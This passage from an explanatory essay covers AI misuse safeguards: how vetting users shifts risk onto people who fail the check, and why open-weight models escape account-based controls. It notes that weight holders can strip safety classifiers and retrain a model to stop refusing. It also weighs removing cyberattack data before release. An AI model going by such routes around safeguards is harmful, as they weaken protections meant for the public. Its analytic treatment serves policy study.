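Vetting could also make things worse for people outside the programme. In the earlier example, one applicant in 1,000 meant harm, but the rate among those who failed the check would be about one in 100. The company would then have a stronger reason to block requests from this group, even though about 99% of its members were honest. Many honest people would never apply, so people outside the programme would be less risky overall than those who failed the check, but they would still face whatever restrictions the company set for anyone it hadn't vetted.

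But a provider that can't tell its users apart may exclude even more people. Anthropic, for example, had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures require users to reach the model through a company. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a private copy. They need no account, so nobody can check their identity, keep a history of their requests or ban them. They can leave out any safety classifier that came with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A cloud company that rents out computers could check its customers, but not people who own their hardware.

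The developer can still change what the model learns before publishing it, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. Suppose the previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and the new one would score 90% without the removal and 80% with it. The removal would double the new model's failure rate but cancel only a sixth of its improvement.

A developer may struggle to remove more than that, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which honest users need too. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the removed material, though this would take some skill and money. Removal may work better in biology if the dangerous knowledge is rarer and easier to separate from the rest.

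Vetting for closed models also achieves less when other models' weights are public, because an attacker can download one of those models instead, just as they can switch to a less guarded competitor. As freely available models improve, the companies that run closed models will have to keep revising which requests require vetting.
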